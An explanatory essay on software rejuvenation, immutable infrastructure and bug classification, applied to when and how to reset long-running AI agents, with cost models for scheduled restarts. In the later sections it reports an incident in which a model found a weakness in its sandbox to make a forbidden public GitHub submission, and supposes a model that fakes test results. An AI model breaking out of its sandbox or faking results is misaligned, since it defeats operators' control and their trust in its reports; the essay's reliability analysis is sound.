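# Software rejuvenation and immutable infrastructure as precedents for resetting AI agents

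## What are software rejuvenation and immutable infrastructure, and why does restarting work?

Software rejuvenation is the practice of deliberately stopping a running program and restarting it from a clean internal state before it fails. Engineers use it to counter software aging, in which a program fails more often or performs worse the longer it runs. Aging happens because the state around the code changes as memory fills up, files stay open, and small rounding errors add up. A related practice, immutable infrastructure, replaces the whole server instead of restarting the program on it. Both practices are relevant to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a long task with tools and a working memory. The people who run agents have to decide when to end a session and start a fresh one, and what the new session should inherit.

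The term comes from AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) defined it in *Software rejuvenation* as "gracefully terminating an application and immediately restarting it at a clean internal state". A program that exits gracefully can finish its current work and close its files, whereas a crash can leave a file half written. Huang and colleagues proposed periodically restarting continuously running servers during their idlest hours to increase overall availability, and restarting long computations from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the intermediate results) at regular intervals to make them more likely to finish. They also wrote a module that programmers could easily add to existing Unix programs, and a model of when the benefit of such restarts outweighs the downtime they cause.

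Their main case was the part of a telephone operations system that collects billing data. Such a collector suits planned restarts because it has to run continuously, an unplanned stop puts revenue at risk, and phone traffic has quiet hours in which a short planned stop costs little. Other operators adopted the practice later or had already arrived at it independently. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan's *Software Rejuvenation* describes a real-time system that collected billing data for most telephone exchanges in the United States, whose operators even rebooted the hardware. It also lists AT&T's switching software, which an occasional reboot restored to its peak service rate, and the Apache web server, which kills and recreates its worker processes after a certain number of requests.

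### One memory leak, from the lost block to the crash

Suppose a server receives call records over a network. For each record, it requests a block of memory, copies the record in, processes it and releases the block. Because of a bug, when a record arrives damaged, the function logs an error and returns without releasing the block. The program no longer has the block's address, so it can't use or release the block, and the memory allocator still counts it as occupied.

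Losing one kilobyte has no noticeable effect on a machine that can give the process 4 gigabytes. But if ten damaged records arrive every second, the server leaks 10 kilobytes a second, or about 860 megabytes a day. If it needs 1 gigabyte for its proper work, the other 3 gigabytes last about three and a half days. For most of that time the server performs normally. Then physical memory runs short, the operating system starts moving pages of memory to disk, and responses slow down. Finally a request for memory fails. Programmers rarely test the code that handles this failure, so the program may well try to use a block it never received, and crash. Alternatively, the operating system may kill the process to protect the rest of the machine. The function that made the failed request probably has nothing wrong with it, which is one reason a crash report is a poor guide to a leak.

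If the server is restarted on the second night instead, the operating system recovers the leaked memory. It keeps its own table of which pages belong to which process, so when the process ends, it takes back all of that process's pages, including any the program no longer had an address for. It also closes the process's open files and network connections and releases its locks. The new process starts at 1 gigabyte and has another three and a half days before it reaches the limit. The early return is still in the code, so the leak begins again with the next damaged record, but restarting every night would keep the server from ever reaching the limit.

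Software can age without leaking resources. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known fatal case, in which a Patriot air-defence battery near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to detect an incoming Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The missile hit a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring about 100. A rounding error in the battery's control computer had grown with operating time until the computer classified the paths of attacking missiles as harmless. Restarting the system would have reset the error to zero. According to Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, a warning had gone out that a "very long" running time could affect accuracy, but it did not tell the troops how many hours that meant or that restarting every eight hours would help.

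### Replacing the server instead of restarting the program

Immutable infrastructure is the practice of never changing a server or container after it is deployed (a container is an isolated environment that holds one program and everything it needs). Engineers build and test an image, which is a stored, versioned package, and start identical copies from it. To change a setting or apply a security patch, they build a new image and replace the running copies with new ones. This guards against configuration drift, the unrecorded differences that build up between a running system and its specification as people log in and adjust things by hand. In the leak example, restarting the process would clear the leaked memory but leave a hand-edited configuration file unchanged on the server's disk. Starting a new server from the image would remove that edit too.

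### Which bugs go away

Restarting doesn't fix every bug, and that observation led to a useful classification of bugs. Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, divided software faults into two kinds in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). A Bohrbug, named after Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes the same failure whenever the program receives the same input. A Heisenbug seems to vanish when someone looks for it, and usually does not recur if the program returns to a quiet state and repeats the operation.

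Gray conjectured that most faults in production software disappear when the operation is retried. Design reviews, testing and months or years of use remove most of the bugs that cause a failure every time. The remaining bugs cause failures only under rare conditions, such as a momentary device fault, a full storage area, an overflowing counter, or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order (a race condition). A retry will probably succeed because the conditions will have changed slightly and the program was working shortly before the failure.

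Gray reported one experiment, on Tandem's spooler, the program that queues print jobs. Tandem built it as a set of processes that checked their own work and stopped at the first sign of error. When one stopped, a partner process took over and retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found 132 software faults in the error logs of several dozen systems, and only one was a Bohrbug. He also cited a study of IBM's mainframe operating system, in which about 90% of the faults in system software had a recovery routine, and those routines kept the system running 76% of the time.

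The spooler figure covers only one mature program. An error log records occurrences, so a single frequent bug may account for many of the 132 entries. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan cite a later study of Tandem failures in which 70% were transient, a large majority but well below 131 in 132. Software also caused only some of Tandem's failures. Gray examined 166 system failures reported over seven months and excluded early failures of new products and failures of disks that had no duplicate. Software caused 25% of the remaining 107 and system administration 42%, and a restart does not correct operator errors such as unplugging the wrong module.

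Later authors refined the scheme by using the name Mandelbug, after the chaotic Mandelbrot set, for any fault whose causes are so tangled that the failure looks random. They kept Heisenbug for the Mandelbugs that change their behaviour under observation. Grottke and Trivedi (2007), in *Fighting Bugs*, explain how a deterministic machine can produce such faults. The failure may appear long after the faulty code runs, so repeating the user's last few steps may miss the ones that caused it. The failure also depends on other parts of the software system, which the user neither sees nor controls. Weiss and colleagues give an example in which faulty code puts a wrong value in one variable, and the program uses it to compute a second. A correct value then overwrites the first variable before the second causes a visible error, so memory holds no trace of the origin when the error appears.

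Aging-related bugs are a subclass of Mandelbugs. They depend on what has accumulated since the program started, as the leak and the Patriot's rounding error do. In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) matched a remedy to each class. Testers can isolate and remove Bohrbugs before release. For a Mandelbug, a retry after the failure may be enough, without a change to the code. Aging-related bugs can make the failure rate rise, so it is worth acting before a failure.

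They then classified the faults found in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions run by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Weiss and colleagues report 520 faults, of which 61.4% were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. They also report that 4.4% were aging-related, without making clear whether this is a share of all the faults or only of the Mandelbugs. It is probably a share of all the faults, because 23 out of 520 is 4.4%, and no whole number out of the 190 or so Mandelbugs gives that percentage. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, Chillarege (2011) used a different method to estimate that roughly 20 to 40% of faults in the field are Mandelbugs, which is consistent with the spacecraft figure.

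Gray found almost no Bohrbugs and the NASA study found a majority of them, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Gray looked at whether a retry worked each time a fault struck. In the NASA study, Grottke and colleagues sorted faults by type, so a bug that struck once counted as much as one that struck every week. Gray's approach is more relevant to deciding whether to restart a failing system, though his sample is weaker. The spacecraft data still show the limits of restarting, since fewer than one fault in twenty was the kind that scheduled restarts are meant to prevent, and about three in five would have come back with the same input even after a clean restart.

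### The rule, and what it leaves unfixed

In all these classes, a restart leaves the defect in the code, so restarting helps only if it removes a condition that the defect needs to cause harm. It can do that only when the condition is in volatile state, such as process memory, which a restart discards. If the condition is in durable state, such as a database or a file on disk, or arrives anew with each input, the new process encounters it again.

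Randomness is therefore a less reliable guide than it seems to whether a restart will clear a fault. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan note that a program may exhaust a resource in exactly the same way every time. They call such a fault an aging-related Bohrbug, whereas the later scheme classes all aging-related bugs as Mandelbugs. Under either label, a restart clears a fully predictable memory leak, because the leaked blocks are in process memory. Conversely, in one of Gray's designs for backup processes, the backup executes the same instructions as the primary, in lockstep, on a second processor. This protects well against broken hardware but not at all against Heisenbugs, since both copies hold the same state and fail in the same way at the same moment. A second copy helps against such bugs only if its state differs from the first's in whatever triggers the failure.

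The rule also explains why operators can fix a failure by restarting without knowing its cause. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) observes that rebooting cures a significant fraction of failures in large Internet systems even when nobody knows the exact cause. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) reports that retrying, rebooting and switching over to an identical replica all work in practice, with an IBM server cluster and Avaya's gateway servers as examples. An identical replica runs the same code with the same bugs, so switching to it must cure the failure by changing the state or the surroundings.

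Spinellis (2007) objected to scheduled restarts in a reply to Grottke and Trivedi. He accepted retrying and replicating, given proper logs, because the maintainers then learn that something is wrong. But he argued that restarting at regular intervals hides latent bugs and lowers the standard that people expect of software. In his example, complaints and jokes about the blue crash screen in Windows pushed Microsoft to track down the bugs. If early versions had rebooted every night as a feature, many of those bugs would have gone undetected for years. He offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. In the leak example, the nightly restart keeps the server from crashing, so no one looks for the early return. Saving the evidence first answers part of the objection. In the typical outage that Gray describes, the operator spends about five minutes copying the system's state for later analysis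 before restarting anything. A scheduled restart can include the same step, though someone then has to read the copy.

Fixing the bug requires installing a new version, whereas a restart runs the old one again. The two look similar with immutable infrastructure, because both replace the old copy with a fresh one started from an image. Restarting from the same image clears state but keeps every defect and adds none. Starting from a new image also changes the code, which can cure a Bohrbug but can also introduce new bugs. Gray's data give reasons both for and against installing new versions. Many outages at Tandem's customers came from known bugs whose fixes were available but not yet installed. Yet about a third of all reported failures came from new products with recurring problems, and maintenance was the largest single cause among the rest. Gray passes on the advice to install a software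 fix only if the bug is causing outages, and otherwise to wait for a major release and test it carefully before installing it.

### The layers of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. That text, called the context window, serves as the agent's working memory. Many harnesses also let the agent save notes for later sessions and give it a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can run code and keep files.

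An agent reset ends the session and starts a fresh instance with an empty context. The reset may keep or discard the stored notes. Compaction is a milder step in which the harness replaces a long context with a summary so the same session can continue. The table lists each layer with its nearest counterpart in ordinary software and shows how four operations affect that layer.

| Layer of the agent | Counterpart in ordinary software | Compaction | Reset, notes and sandbox kept | Reset, notes erased and sandbox rebuilt | New version, notes and sandbox kept |
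|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Program code | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Replaces, if the model is new |
| Instructions and tools | Configuration and libraries | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Replaces, if they have changed |
| Context window | Process memory | Clears in part; the summary stays | Clears | Clears | Clears |
| Stored notes | Database | Keeps | Keeps | Clears | Keeps |
| Sandbox files | Server's local disk | Keeps | Keeps | Clears | Keeps |
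| Effects in the outside world | Messages sent, payments made | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

An agent repairing a failing test might misread an error message and conclude that the database is read-only. Because that conclusion stays in the context, the model rereads it before every later step, and the agent spends an hour working around a restriction that does not exist. A reset removes the mistake as completely as it removes leaked memory. But if the agent also wrote "database is read-only" in its notes, and the reset keeps them, the next instance inherits the mistake. If the agent rewrote a configuration file in the sandbox because of the mistake, the changed file stays until someone rebuilds the sandbox. No action in the table can undo an email the agent sent to the database's owner. And if a badly worded tool description caused the error, every new session will include the same wording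 until a new version corrects it.

The analogy is inexact in places. An agent's instructions correspond to the program only if the agent cannot edit them. Some harnesses keep standing instructions in a file that the agent can write to, which makes the file durable state like any other note.

The model's weights, in the top row, set the firmest limit on what a reset can fix. In ordinary use a session does not change the weights, so a reset has nothing to clear there, and a disposition held in them returns with every fresh instance. An operator may miss this because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Suppose a model tends to fake a test result in one run out of ten. An operator who catches it and resets the agent will see an honest run nine times out of ten, and may conclude that the reset worked. The fault would count as a Heisenbug under Gray's test for the spooler, which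 is whether a second try succeeds, even though it is in the weights, the layer that corresponds to code.

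## Do AI agents get worse the longer they run?

Restarting a program on a schedule helps only if the program becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. Engineers describe this with the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. A server with a memory leak has a rising hazard rate, because it is safe on the first day and close to a crash on the fourth. If the hazard rate is constant, restarting doesn't help, since the fresh copy is as likely to fail in the next hour as the old one. The case for resetting AI agents on a schedule therefore depends on whether their hazard rate rises during a session.

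Counting the errors at each step of a single run measures whether an agent gets worse as it runs. This method has found error rates that rise in some models. People often confuse it with comparing how often agents succeed at short and long tasks, which doesn't measure the effect of running time. That comparison has found a hazard rate that falls in all the models tested.

An agent ages only if its accuracy per step falls as it runs, so a lower success rate on longer tasks is not enough to show aging. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t, which shrinks as t grows even though p never changes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the longest task a model can finish with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step,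 the agent has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for such a fall with a very easy task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. The researchers used open-weight models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

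All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake so far dropped below 50% within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% a turn to cause that drop, well above the model's error rate on turn one. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as right if the model had correctly updated its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score also fell over the run.

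Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the fraction of wrong answers, although the number of turns stayed the same. A model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suspect this happens because models learn largely by predicting how a text will continue, and the most plausible continuation of a list full of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

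Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), overcame the effect of length. They were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse as the history filled with errors.

Self-conditioning is software aging in the strict sense, and a reset clears it because the errors that cause it are in the context. A memory leak grows with the amount of work a program does, because the program keeps failing to release memory it no longer needs. Self-conditioning comes from the agent's own errors instead, so a run with no early mistakes does not age in this way. This matters for scheduling resets, because two sessions of the same length can be in very different condition.

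Sinha and colleagues also tried something close to a continuous reset by letting Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns. The smaller this window was, the longer the model stayed accurate. But the task suits this method unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. In most real work, something from step 3 may matter at step 300. Telling the models to check their previous total at each turn worked less well. It helped Gemma3 early on, but the extra text filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed faster.

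### Thinking models

The most important result for present-day agents is that the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when thinking was switched on. Thinking models write out their reasoning before they answer, and learn to do so through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed level whatever the fraction of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

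Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of it. The harness also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that the training matters and that writing out the reasoning is not enough.

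Leading agents now run on thinking models, so this finding weakens the case for scheduled resets if it carries over from 100 turns of addition to real work. It may not, because an agent repairing a large program has to build on its earlier work, including its mistakes, whereas a model adding numbers from a list can ignore its earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues made a rough estimate for more realistic tasks by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These figures deserve little weight because Sinha's team sorted the failures by hand and had no edited histories for comparison. An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its own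 past behaviour, or it may be unable to come up with a better one.

### When the task gets harder as it goes on

An agent may get worse at one part of its job and not at others, which a single error rate can hide. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three abilities separately over 400 steps. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, kept a ledger. For each new record it had to copy a code and add two numbers; increase a counter by one; and say whether the code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the task 20 times and then repeated it on a second machine.

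The counter was right in all 8,000 steps. The rate of copying and addition errors stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step in every part of the run, although the data do not rule out a doubling. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first error of this kind rose nearly sixfold, from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it.

The job changed during the run, so the increase in errors does not by itself show aging. Codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps occurred in both halves of the run, and the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors came from codes that returned after 150 or 300 steps, which cannot happen early, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old. It made 1 such false report in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it, when there were hundreds of old codes to confuse with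 a new one. Serval notes that the design cannot separate the effect of elapsed time from that of context length or the number of codes to remember.

A reset would not help with this. The new instance would have fewer codes to confuse, but it would miss every repeat of a code seen before the reset unless the harness gave it the list of earlier codes.

Serval also tested whether the model recovers from a wrong value in its context. Partway through each run, he replaced the counter in the model's latest answer with a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number without correcting it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

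Reminders also worked under harsher conditions. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every message, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. It failed in none when the true count was given after each block. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable: of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. So an operator who knows the right value may not need to reset the agent, but may have to keep repeating that value. The experiment supplied the correct count from outside, and a working system would need an equally trustworthy source.

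These results come from one small model on an artificial task. Larger models in the same family did much better. After step 173, the rate of first errors in spotting duplicates was 0.013 per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion and about 0.0005 for the 32-billion.

### Drift that levels off

A model may also drift gradually from its instructions, in tone or purpose, without making any single clear mistake. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured this drift by comparing each model's predictions with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next word and grows as their predictions differ more.

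The study used two settings. In one, a model rewrote a passage under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while the user kept asking for something more casual. In the other, models played customers with a set goal in simulated retail and airline service. In both, the divergence fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model rather than continuing to grow. Restating the goal twice during the customer-service conversations lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%.

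If drift does level off within a few turns, scheduled resets would do little to reduce it, because each new session would soon drift to the same level. But the conversations tested lasted only about 8 to 10 turns, too short to reveal a slow drift over hundreds of steps, and the models were small or old by 2026 standards.

The statistical argument for a stable level is also weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line relating each change in divergence to the level just before it, and took the negative slope as evidence of a force pulling the model back. But readings that scatter randomly around a fixed level give a slope of −1 without any such force, and five of their six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.43. The sixth, −2.44, taken literally, would mean that every departure from the level reverses direction and grows by 44% at the next turn, so the divergence would never settle.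 The reminders also did not always lower the fitted level, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. The remaining evidence is only that the divergence did not climb over a short conversation.

### Success on longer tasks

The second kind of measurement comes mostly from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, security and machine learning, timed people doing them, and recorded how often agents succeeded. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that the agents' success rates fell roughly exponentially with task length, as if each agent had a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of the two-hour ones.

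The rule also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks are a series of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

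In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton, which fitted a Weibull curve to the METR data, persuaded him. The curve adds a second number, the shape k, which lets the hazard rate change with task length. If T is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. Setting k = 1 gives Ord's original rule. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

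Every model had a k below 1. The leading models were between about 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord puts the typical agent near 0.6 and people at about 0.37. At k = 0.6, doubling the task length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter. If an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate gives it a 6% chance on a four-hour task, while k = 0.6 gives it 20%. On short tasks, k = 0.6 lowers the predicted success rate instead, and the longest task the agent would complete 99% of the time shrinks from 52 seconds to about 3. Ord warns that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and puts that 99% length about twenty times higher, so estimates for very high success rates remain uncertain.

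### Why a falling hazard says little about age

The METR data do not support the idea that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs, which a hazard rate that falls "as a task goes on" might suggest. If agents did become safer with time, a reset would replace a safer agent with a riskier one.

One reason is that METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, and an agent may finish two hours of human work in ten minutes. The data also show only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The curve comes from comparing different tasks, not from tracking the hazard rate within a run. Longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways, so the curve mixes the effects of length and difficulty.

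Even with the right unit, the average hazard rate can be misleading, because it can fall while the rate for each task stays constant. Suppose half of a set of tasks are hard, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 an hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.05 an hour. The average starts at 0.275. But the agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, so after a few hours most of the attempts still running are on easy tasks, and the average falls.

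| Hours | Hard tasks still going | Easy tasks still going | Average hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.275 |
| 1 | 61% | 95% | 0.225 |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 0.180 |
| 5 | 8% | 78% | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 61% | 0.055 |

After five hours, the average hazard rate is about a third of its starting value, even though the agent has not improved on any task. The same sorting can hide real aging. If the hazard rate on every task rose steadily by 50% over those five hours, the average would still fall from 0.275 to about 0.11.

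Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper: the rate could be constant for every task but not in the aggregate. The 2026 note does not discuss this. The same caution applies to the low k for people, since METR's human results combine people of different ability. A k below 1 is therefore compatible with agents that get worse during a session, stay the same or improve, so operators cannot use it to decide how often to reset an agent.

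### What the laboratories report

Companies that run agents for hours at a time have described problems with long runs, mostly without giving figures. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reports two problems in long coding sessions. Models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills, and some also start wrapping up too early as they approach what they take to be its limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction was not enough, and the harness had to reset the agent with a structured handoff covering the state of the work and the next steps. Resetting dealt with both problems, but it made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay to each run.

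With Claude Opus 4.5, the habit largely disappeared and the engineer dropped the resets. The agents then worked in one continuous session, with automatic compaction to keep the context within bounds. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that the behaviour was gone on the new model and that the resets "had become dead weight". A trade-press report, InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (April 2026), still presented context resets as part of the design, which shows how easily such advice can keep being repeated after the model it was meant for has been replaced.

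The context triggered context anxiety, but the underlying tendency came from the model's weights. Resetting the context therefore helped only for a while, and switching to a new model removed the tendency itself.

The next model, Opus 4.6, needed even less support. Its builder agent worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. A separate checking agent still found features that were displayed but did not work, such as a record button that captured no sound. Anthropic does not say whether such omissions became more common late in the session.

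These are one engineer's observations from reading logs and trying the finished programs, and they include no hourly error counts. The runs suggest that full resets had become unnecessary for this work, but because compaction stayed on throughout, they don't show that a context can keep growing for hours without harm. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* claims that a later model keeps to the user's context and preferences over tasks that take days, where previous models might have lost track and needed reminding. Anthropic is describing its own product, however, and offers no measurements to support the claim.

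OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and training aimed at this weakness produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no error rates and does not say how long the runs were. This weakness is different from self-conditioning, and the Qwen3 result does not rule it out, because a model that ignores its old mistakes can still forget an instruction it received hours earlier.

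OpenAI also warns that long runs give a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. This risk grows with running time even if the agent doesn't age. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of a serious mistake each hour, it would have a 21% chance of making at least one in a day. Twenty-four fresh one-hour sessions would carry the same total risk.

One of OpenAI's incidents doesn't fit either pattern well. The company had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but its benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. A search like this can build on its own failed attempts, so the chance of a breakout may well rise during a session. A reset after half an hour might have interrupted the search, provided the agent had left itself no notes, but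 this is a guess from a single case. OpenAI responded by pausing access, retraining the model and monitoring whole runs instead of single actions.

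## When does a scheduled restart pay?

Scheduled restarts are worthwhile when the failures they prevent would do more harm than the unnecessary restarts do. Engineers first worked out this balance for machine parts, and the same calculation applies to programs. Restarting on a schedule is justified only if the hazard rate rises with age and a failure does more harm than a planned restart. Stuck jobs need a different calculation because the aim is to finish sooner, and a restart can help even when nothing is aging.

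### The age-replacement formula

Under an age-replacement policy, the operator restarts a program once it has run for T hours, or when it fails, whichever comes first. Over many such cycles, the cost per hour is

C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f (1 − R(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

Here c_p is the cost of a planned restart, and c_f is the cost of a failure, including the restart that follows it. R(t) is the chance that a freshly started program is still working after t hours. The top line is the average cost of one cycle. A cycle costs c_p if the program reaches age T, which happens with probability R(T), and c_f if it fails first. The integral below it is the average length of a cycle in hours. The National Academies' *Mathematical Model to Determine Optimum Parts Replacement* gives the same formula for replacing worn parts. The formula assumes that every restart makes the program as good as new and takes too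 little time to matter.

To find the best interval, compare running on for a little longer with restarting now. Running on adds (c_f − c_p) h(T) an hour to the expected bill, where h(T) is the hazard rate at age T, because a failure costs c_f − c_p more than the planned restart it pre-empts. Setting the derivative of C(T) to zero shows that the best moment to restart is when this extra cost has caught up with the average cost of the whole policy:

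(c_f − c_p) h(T) = C(T)

The operator does best never to schedule a restart if a failure costs no more than a planned restart, or if the hazard rate is constant or falling. In the first case, the left side is never positive, so it never reaches C(T). The second case follows from the fact that C(T) is the sum of the planned restart's cost spread over the cycle and (c_f − c_p) times the average hazard rate since the start. When the hazard rate is constant or falling, that average is at least as high as the current rate, so C(T) stays above the left side at every age.

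In this example, the Weibull curve is R(t) = exp(−(t/100)^k), with a scale of 100 hours, and a failure costs as much as 20 planned restarts. The table gives the cost per hour, in planned restarts, for three values of the shape k.

| Restart every | k = 2 (rising hazard) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.6 (falling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.119 | 0.295 | 0.610 |
| 23 hours | 0.088 | 0.239 | 0.417 |
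| 50 hours | 0.113 | 0.215 | 0.303 |
| 100 hours | 0.174 | 0.206 | 0.235 |
| Never | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.133 |

With k = 2, the best restart interval is about 23 hours and cuts the cost by 61%. The same schedule raises the cost by 19% when the hazard rate is constant, and roughly triples it when k = 0.6. An operator who wrongly assumes aging can therefore lose more than they would have saved if they had been right.

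The exact interval matters much less than the shape parameter k. With k = 2, any interval from about 15 to 35 hours gives a cost within 10% of the minimum. An operator who is confident that the program ages can therefore start from a rough guess.

ReliaWiki's *Maintenance Planning*, a reference work for reliability engineers, treats scheduled replacement as worthwhile only if a failure costs much more than the replacement. With k = 2, a best interval exists whenever a failure costs more than a planned restart, but the saving may be trivial. If a failure cost only twice as much as a planned restart, the best interval would be about 109 hours and the saving about 3%.

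A rising hazard rate may also level off too low to justify scheduled restarts. Without planned restarts, the cost per hour is c_f divided by the mean time to failure. If the hazard rate levels off, scheduled restarts reduce this cost only if (c_f − c_p) times the final hazard rate exceeds it. When a failure costs 20 times as much as a planned restart, the final hazard rate must be more than about 5% above one divided by the mean time to failure.

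### Restarting when the program enters a risky state

The age-replacement formula uses only the program's age. Huang and colleagues instead modelled the program's condition, with four states. A program begins in a robust state, in which it doesn't fail. Later it enters a failure-probable state, in which it still works but may fail at any time. It then either fails and is repaired, or the operator restarts it before it fails. Either way, it returns to the robust state.

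They assumed that the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving a state in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the program has been in it. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) points out that this leaves only two candidates for the cheapest policy: restart as soon as the program becomes failure-probable, or never restart. If it is worth waiting one more minute in the failure-probable state, it will be worth waiting another minute after that, because the chance of failing in the next minute stays the same.

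Whether restarting as soon as the program enters the risky state costs less than never restarting depends on how long that state would last. Suppose the robust state lasts 240 hours on average, a failure again costs as much as 20 planned restarts, and the downtime is short enough to ignore. Restarting at once costs one planned restart every 240 hours, or 0.0042 planned restarts an hour. If the program would otherwise run for another 240 hours on average before failing, never restarting costs 20 planned restarts every 480 hours, or 0.042 an hour, ten times as much. If it would run for another 360 days on average, never restarting costs only 0.0023 an hour, and restarting at once costs nearly twice as much.

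Both teams assume that the operator can see when the program becomes failure-probable. Without that knowledge, the operator has to schedule restarts by the program's age. The hazard rate rises with age even though all the separate times are exponential, because an older program is more likely to have entered the risky state. In the example with two periods of 240 hours, the best fixed interval is about 99 hours and costs 0.023 an hour. That is a little over half the cost of never restarting, but more than five times the cost of restarting as soon as the program becomes failure-probable. In the 360-day example, no fixed interval is better than never restarting, because the hazard rate levels off only 3% above one divided by the mean time to failure and would have to reach 5% above it.

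### When it is best to wait a while

Real programs rarely switch from safe to risky in one step. Dohi and colleagues kept the four states but made the model a semi-Markov process, in which the time spent in a state can follow any distribution. In their version, the operator restarts the program a fixed time after it becomes failure-probable. The model assigns an hourly cost to downtime and assumes that a repair takes longer than a planned restart and costs more per hour.

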